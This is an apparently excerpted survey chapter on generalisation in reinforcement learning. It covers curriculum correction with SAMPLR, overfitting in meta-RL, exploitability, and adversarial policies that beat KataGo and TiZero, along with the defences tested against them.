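| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with fixed odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic amount | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

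SAMPLR did as well as the simpler remedy under realistic conditions and much better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR did worst throughout because it selected too little ice, not because it made its drivers too cautious. It probably selected too little ice because regret estimates are larger on tracks where high returns are possible. A developer therefore cannot assume that a curriculum will exaggerate the difficult conditions.

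SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to any state and the real-world probability of each condition. Jiang and colleagues used a perfect second simulator and exact probabilities. The correction would be less accurate if either were only approximate.

### Adaptation that works only on familiar tasks

An agent trained with meta-RL can overfit even if it doesn't memorise individual tasks, because it may learn a way of adapting that suits only its training tasks. For example, if every hidden rule in training involves bringing two objects together, the agent may learn to try pairs of objects and never test for any other kind of rule.

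The AdA team compared a pool of 200 million training tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with a pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, and the gain was greatest on the tasks where scores were lowest. The team tested two network sizes, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. They take this as a sign that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool.

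Even 200 million tasks may be less varied than they seem, because they reuse the same 4,000 worlds with different games. The team reports only scores on held-out tasks, from one run per version. Without scores on the training tasks, it is hard to tell whether the smaller pool led to memorisation or just gave the agent less variety to learn from.

Both pools and the test tasks came from the same generator, so the experiment does not show that a larger pool helps with new kinds of task. GameSmith comes closer to showing this, because its results improved as the number of game families grew.

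Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives a theoretical reason to separate the number of tasks from their kind. Liu's upper limit on the gap between training and test performance is a sum that includes the term

√(2D(P‖Q) / (1 − γ)²),

where D(P‖Q) measures how far the training tasks P differ from the test tasks Q, and γ is the discount factor. The number of training tasks does not appear in this term, so adding more tasks of the same kind does not reduce it. A related result covers agents that train on many kinds of task but face only a few of them later. There, adding tasks with little connection to the test can make the guarantee weaker. These are limits on how bad the gap can be, and actual agents may do much better.

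### When training objectives are few

Generating many environments does not help much if the agent pursues the same few goals in all of them. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues demonstrate this in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) using ColorGrid, where each grid cell gives a different reward and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. They varied the number of layouts and the number of reward schemes separately. When trained on few reward schemes, meta-RL did well on those and poorly on new ones. It needed both many layouts and many reward schemes to do well on new tasks.

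Their remedy, MetaBFM, combines meta-RL with a behaviour foundation model, which learns to pursue many possible goals without being given any rewards. The model describes each state s by a list of features φ(s) and each goal by a list of weights z, so that the reward is approximately φ(s)ᵀz. At test time, the agent collects some rewards rᵢ and finds the weights that fit them best:

z* = arg min_z Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)ᵀz)².

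If the features recorded which cell the agent was in, z would be a list of the cells' rewards. The agent then acts as it learned to for the goal z*. MetaBFM trains one policy that can work this way or as an ordinary meta-RL agent, and the user chooses the mode at test time. The agent can also explore before it tries to score.

Grigsby and colleagues tested MetaBFM on four problems:

- **ColorGrid.** With few training rewards, inferring the goal avoided the overfitting of ordinary meta-RL. With more of them, the ordinary mode matched a standard meta-RL agent.
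- **Wind.** The agent walks to a hidden goal in an unknown wind. No training goal was in the upper-left quarter of the map. On goals in that quarter, MetaBFM clearly beat meta-RL and kept improving for more than 20 attempts, although it had trained with only three.
- **Walker.** A simulated two-legged robot trained with 10,000 different bodies, always for walking forwards. Ordinary meta-RL did not respond to new rewards for crouching or walking backwards, while MetaBFM learned from them. On walking forwards, however, inferring the goal did worse than the ordinary mode.
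- **MetaWorld.** A robot arm trained on 45 tasks. MetaBFM failed on five new ones in both modes. When the new goal was only to move the gripper to a hidden position that it had visited while exploring, inferring the goal worked.

MetaBFM can therefore help an agent use movements it already knows for a new purpose, but it doesn't supply skills the agent has never learned. Someone also has to choose the right mode, which is difficult without knowing how unusual the next task will be.

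### What may change with an opponent

Every experiment in this section used single-agent tasks, apart from some of AdA's hand-written tests, and AdA's multi-agent training was cooperative. Adding an opponent could change each of the four failures.

A varied opponent pool probably makes a single level harder to memorise, because an opponent may block a memorised route. But an agent can also learn where one frozen opponent tends to wait on a particular map. MAESTRO returns to difficult pairs of level and opponent, so its student could memorise such details. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens by running a classifier test like Garcin and colleagues' on a competitive agent.

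The range of tasks also grows, because a familiar map can require new skills against an unfamiliar opponent. The opponent may change how it plays while the agent is still adapting. MetaBFM fits one set of weights to all the rewards observed so far, so it would be slow to adjust to such a change.

Curriculum shift changes the most in competitive games. SAMPLR relies on known frequencies, such as a prize being on the left 70 per cent of the time. If an opponent hides the prize and notices that the agent always goes left, the opponent will move it to the right, so SAMPLR has no fixed odds to correct towards. Tossing a coin is a poor choice when the prize is on the left 70 per cent of the time, but against this opponent it is the only strategy that guarantees winning half the time.

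When an agent loses on a new map against a new opponent, the cause could be the map, the opponent or both, so a competitive test has to vary the two separately. Testing all four combinations of familiar and new maps and opponents can distinguish a weakness on new maps from a weakness against new opponents.

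## Overfitting to the opponents in the pool

An agent can beat every opponent in its pool and still lose to a weak opponent that plays in an unfamiliar way. Training corrects the agent's mistakes only in situations that come up against the pool, and even a weak opponent can lead the game into other situations.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes an earlier attack on simulated robots in a game where one robot tries to get past another. The attacker trained for 3 per cent as long as its victim and learned to fall over and curl into a ball. This made the victim unstable, though it would be a poor way to stop most opponents.

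Czempin and Gleave's experiments include Simple Push, a game in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out by watching. Attackers trained against self-play agents found no weakness at first. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the game or the score. The attackers succeeded when there were 50 or more symbols to choose from. The best policy would ignore the symbols, but the self-play agents had apparently never learned to do so.

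### What exploitability measures

In many games one seat has an advantage, so exploitability, the average return of a best response, has to cover both seats. If b₁ and b₂ are the best responses to policy π from the first and second seat, then in a zero-sum game

exploitability(π) = ½ [V₁(b₁, π) + V₂(π, b₂)],

where V₁ and V₂ are the average returns of the first and second player. Any advantage of moving first cancels out, and the result is 0 only if π is an equilibrium strategy.

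Once π is frozen, finding a best response to it is a single-player problem. But an exact solution must cover every possible position, including every possible set of hidden cards. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc, a tiny poker game. The paper describes it as barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and out of reach for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

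In larger games, researchers train an attacker against the frozen agent instead. The attacker's return is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist. Timbers and colleagues trained neural attackers in Leduc poker, where the true exploitability is known, and the attackers' returns reached 86 to 93 per cent of it.

A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In chess, the same method beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from.

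Exploitability is also a poor measure of skill in games like chess. A strong program that loses to one line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The amount of training an attacker needs to beat a program is often more informative.

### The attacks on KataGo

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned through self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search, whose size is measured in visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that with 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players. They trained their attackers as follows:

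1. They froze KataGo and gave the attacker a new network with random weights.
2. The attacker played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but had no access to the weights.
4. It started against an early, weaker version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions and then to versions with more search.

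The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent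 of 50 games.

Human amateurs beat this attacker, which was trained with 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo. KataGo's strength against professionals therefore did not protect it from a player that professionals would easily beat.

The attack also works against other programs, and people can learn to use it. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still modelled KataGo's replies. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other players have used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

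### Three defences, and the attackers that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo-style programs. Each defence made the programs harder to attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
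| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
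| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure of 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work.

KataGo's developer, lightvector, introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-made ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent, and the original attacker stopped winning. On a Go forum, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector explained that the early improvement was mostly in positions close to the final capture, and that recognising the danger sooner would take more training, as the network gradually learned which earlier positions led there. Attackers trained against the defended networks still won with rings of other shapes. In the "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions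 then prevents it from recapturing.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95 per cent of games. They then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended KataGo. This attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defended KataGo searched with 512 visits, but nearly always lost at 4,096 visits, so the defence helped against attacks trained with little computation.

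The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause. The network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to ring attacks. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way as the agent is unlikely to expose a mistake they share, but they did not test this directly.

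### Attacks in other games since then

These results cover Go networks up to May 2024. Experiments in other games, published in 2026, found the same gap between winning matches and resisting attack.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game whose champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin's agent imitates the runner-up and adds a search over the hands its opponent might hold. Two versions of it won 50.5 and 56.6 per cent of games against ByteRL, so the programs were close in strength. But newly trained attackers won about 90 per cent of games against ByteRL and only 62 and 69 per cent against two search agents.

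Search therefore seems to help, as it did in Go, but the attackers still won most of their games. Rubin told the search agents which cards were in the opponent's deck during the attack tests, and ran only one attack against each agent. The gap between ByteRL and the search agents is large, but the difference between the two search agents could easily be due to chance.

In Street Fighter II, Ding trained attackers against the best policy from each of the pool methods compared earlier. League training and PSRO produced policies that were harder to exploit than their starting policy, but with enough training, the attacker won more than half its games against every policy. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

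### MADRID: searching for situations as well as opponents

A Go attacker has to steer the game from an empty board to a position that its victim misjudges. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches for such positions directly. The paper applies MADRID to TiZero, a system that had trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side football in a simulator.

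A level here is the starting position of the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 zones for the ball's starting position and pairs each zone with each of 51 reference policies (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three built-in bots). This gives 8,160 slots, each of which can hold one level.

1. The system fills some slots with random levels.
2. It picks a stored level and its reference policy, then moves the players and the ball slightly at random.
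3. On the new level, the reference policy plays TiZero, and TiZero plays a copy of itself. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match.
4. The system estimates TiZero's regret from the two results, averaged over four repetitions.
5. It stores the new level if the matching slot is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

If π_T is TiZero and π_R the reference policy, the estimate is

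regret(θ, π_R) = V(π_R, π_T; θ) − V(π_T, π_T; θ),

where V is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. For example, if the reference team scores all four times while TiZero concedes to its copy three times and draws once, the estimate is 1 − (−0.75) = 1.75. MADRID found a level with this value.

On purely random levels, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies. On about 90 per cent of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. This figure comes from a search for failures, so it does not measure how often TiZero fails in ordinary matches, and many of the starting positions may never occur in one. Because MADRID keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, the stored values also somewhat overstate how badly TiZero did.

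In the recordings, TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one level, an attacker walked the ball past three defenders and scored.

That goal required both a particular starting position and a slow-moving opponent, so a test that varied only one of them could have missed it. The own goals occurred against TiZero's usual style of play, which points to a weakness in how TiZero handles the situation itself. The regret score does not separate these two kinds of failure. A reference policy can score well because it attacks better than TiZero would from the same position, or because TiZero defends badly against an unfamiliar style.

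### Which opponents to test against

**Cross-play** among methods is cheap once the agents exist, but its ranking depends on who takes part. In this invented tournament, the entries are percentages of games won, and D joins after the first ranking:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average without D | Against D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 43 |
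| B | 40 | – | 55 | 47.5 | 90 | 62 |
| C | 40 | 45 | – | 42.5 | 95 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 10 | 5 | – | – | 35 |

Adding D to the pool moves A from first place to third, even though D finishes last and A, B and C play one another exactly as before. Without D, the results would not show A's weakness.

Strong entrants may not reveal weaknesses either, because they usually play to avoid losing rather than to exploit a particular opponent. In the Leduc poker experiments, a near-equilibrium strategy beat a poorly trained agent by 0.72 points per game, while a best response would have won by 2.39.

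Testing an agent against held-out opponents shows whether it has overfitted to its training opponents. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) introduced the test that Hennes and colleagues later used in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, where agents play matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written programs. An agent that trained against all 43 won by about 220 points per match. Agents that trained against 33 of them won by only 120 to 130 against the other ten, averaged over 50 ways of dividing the programs. The game has only one level, so the drop comes entirely from the change of opponents.

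Testing against a fixed set is also repeatable, but it underestimates the worst case. On average, the most damaging of the 43 programs beat a given program by 316 points, while attackers trained against that program won by 420. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fixed baselines can reward brittle agents that exploit their opponents' particular flaws.

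**Human players** bring ideas from outside the training system and can change their approach between games. They found the low kicks in Street Fighter II. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited KataGo's ring weakness before an attacker found it, even though Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. People could then learn the exploit from the game records.

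Training **a new attacker** is the most demanding of these tests because the attacker learns to exploit the finished agent's mistakes. It also takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the attacker's algorithm, starting point and training time. A useful report therefore includes several attempts and gives the attacker's computation along with its win rate. Cross-play and held-out opponents are still needed to show general strength, since an agent can be hard to exploit without being good at beating weak opponents.

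### Where the remedies stopped working

Attackers need more training to beat an agent that has trained against a larger pool of opponents. Czempin and Gleave trained LaserTag agents against 20 to 80 opponents that were all still learning, then froze the agents and trained new attackers against them. An attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a self-play agent, and almost twice as many to outperform an agent that had trained with 80 opponents. Training with 80 opponents took about 80 times as much computation as self-play, and attackers that kept training still outperformed the agent on average. In Simple Push, two opponents gave about as much protection as 16, probably because the game has only a few basic strategies.

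Repeated adversarial training works well against attacks that the agent has already faced. In Go, it stopped working when the attacker changed the shape of the ring. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attack methods needing less computation could supply enough variety for a full defence, and that PSRO might find such attacks during training, but they tested neither idea.

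The evidence for varied environments is less direct. MAESTRO's student did well in cross-play on unfamiliar maps, but none of its opponents had trained specifically to beat it. The hand-made Go positions are a closer test because they are in effect new starting levels. Training on them protected KataGo only against rings similar to those it had practised. MADRID could supply a much wider range of difficult levels. The MADRID paper proposes training TiZero further on the levels the method found, but does not report whether this makes TiZero harder to beat.
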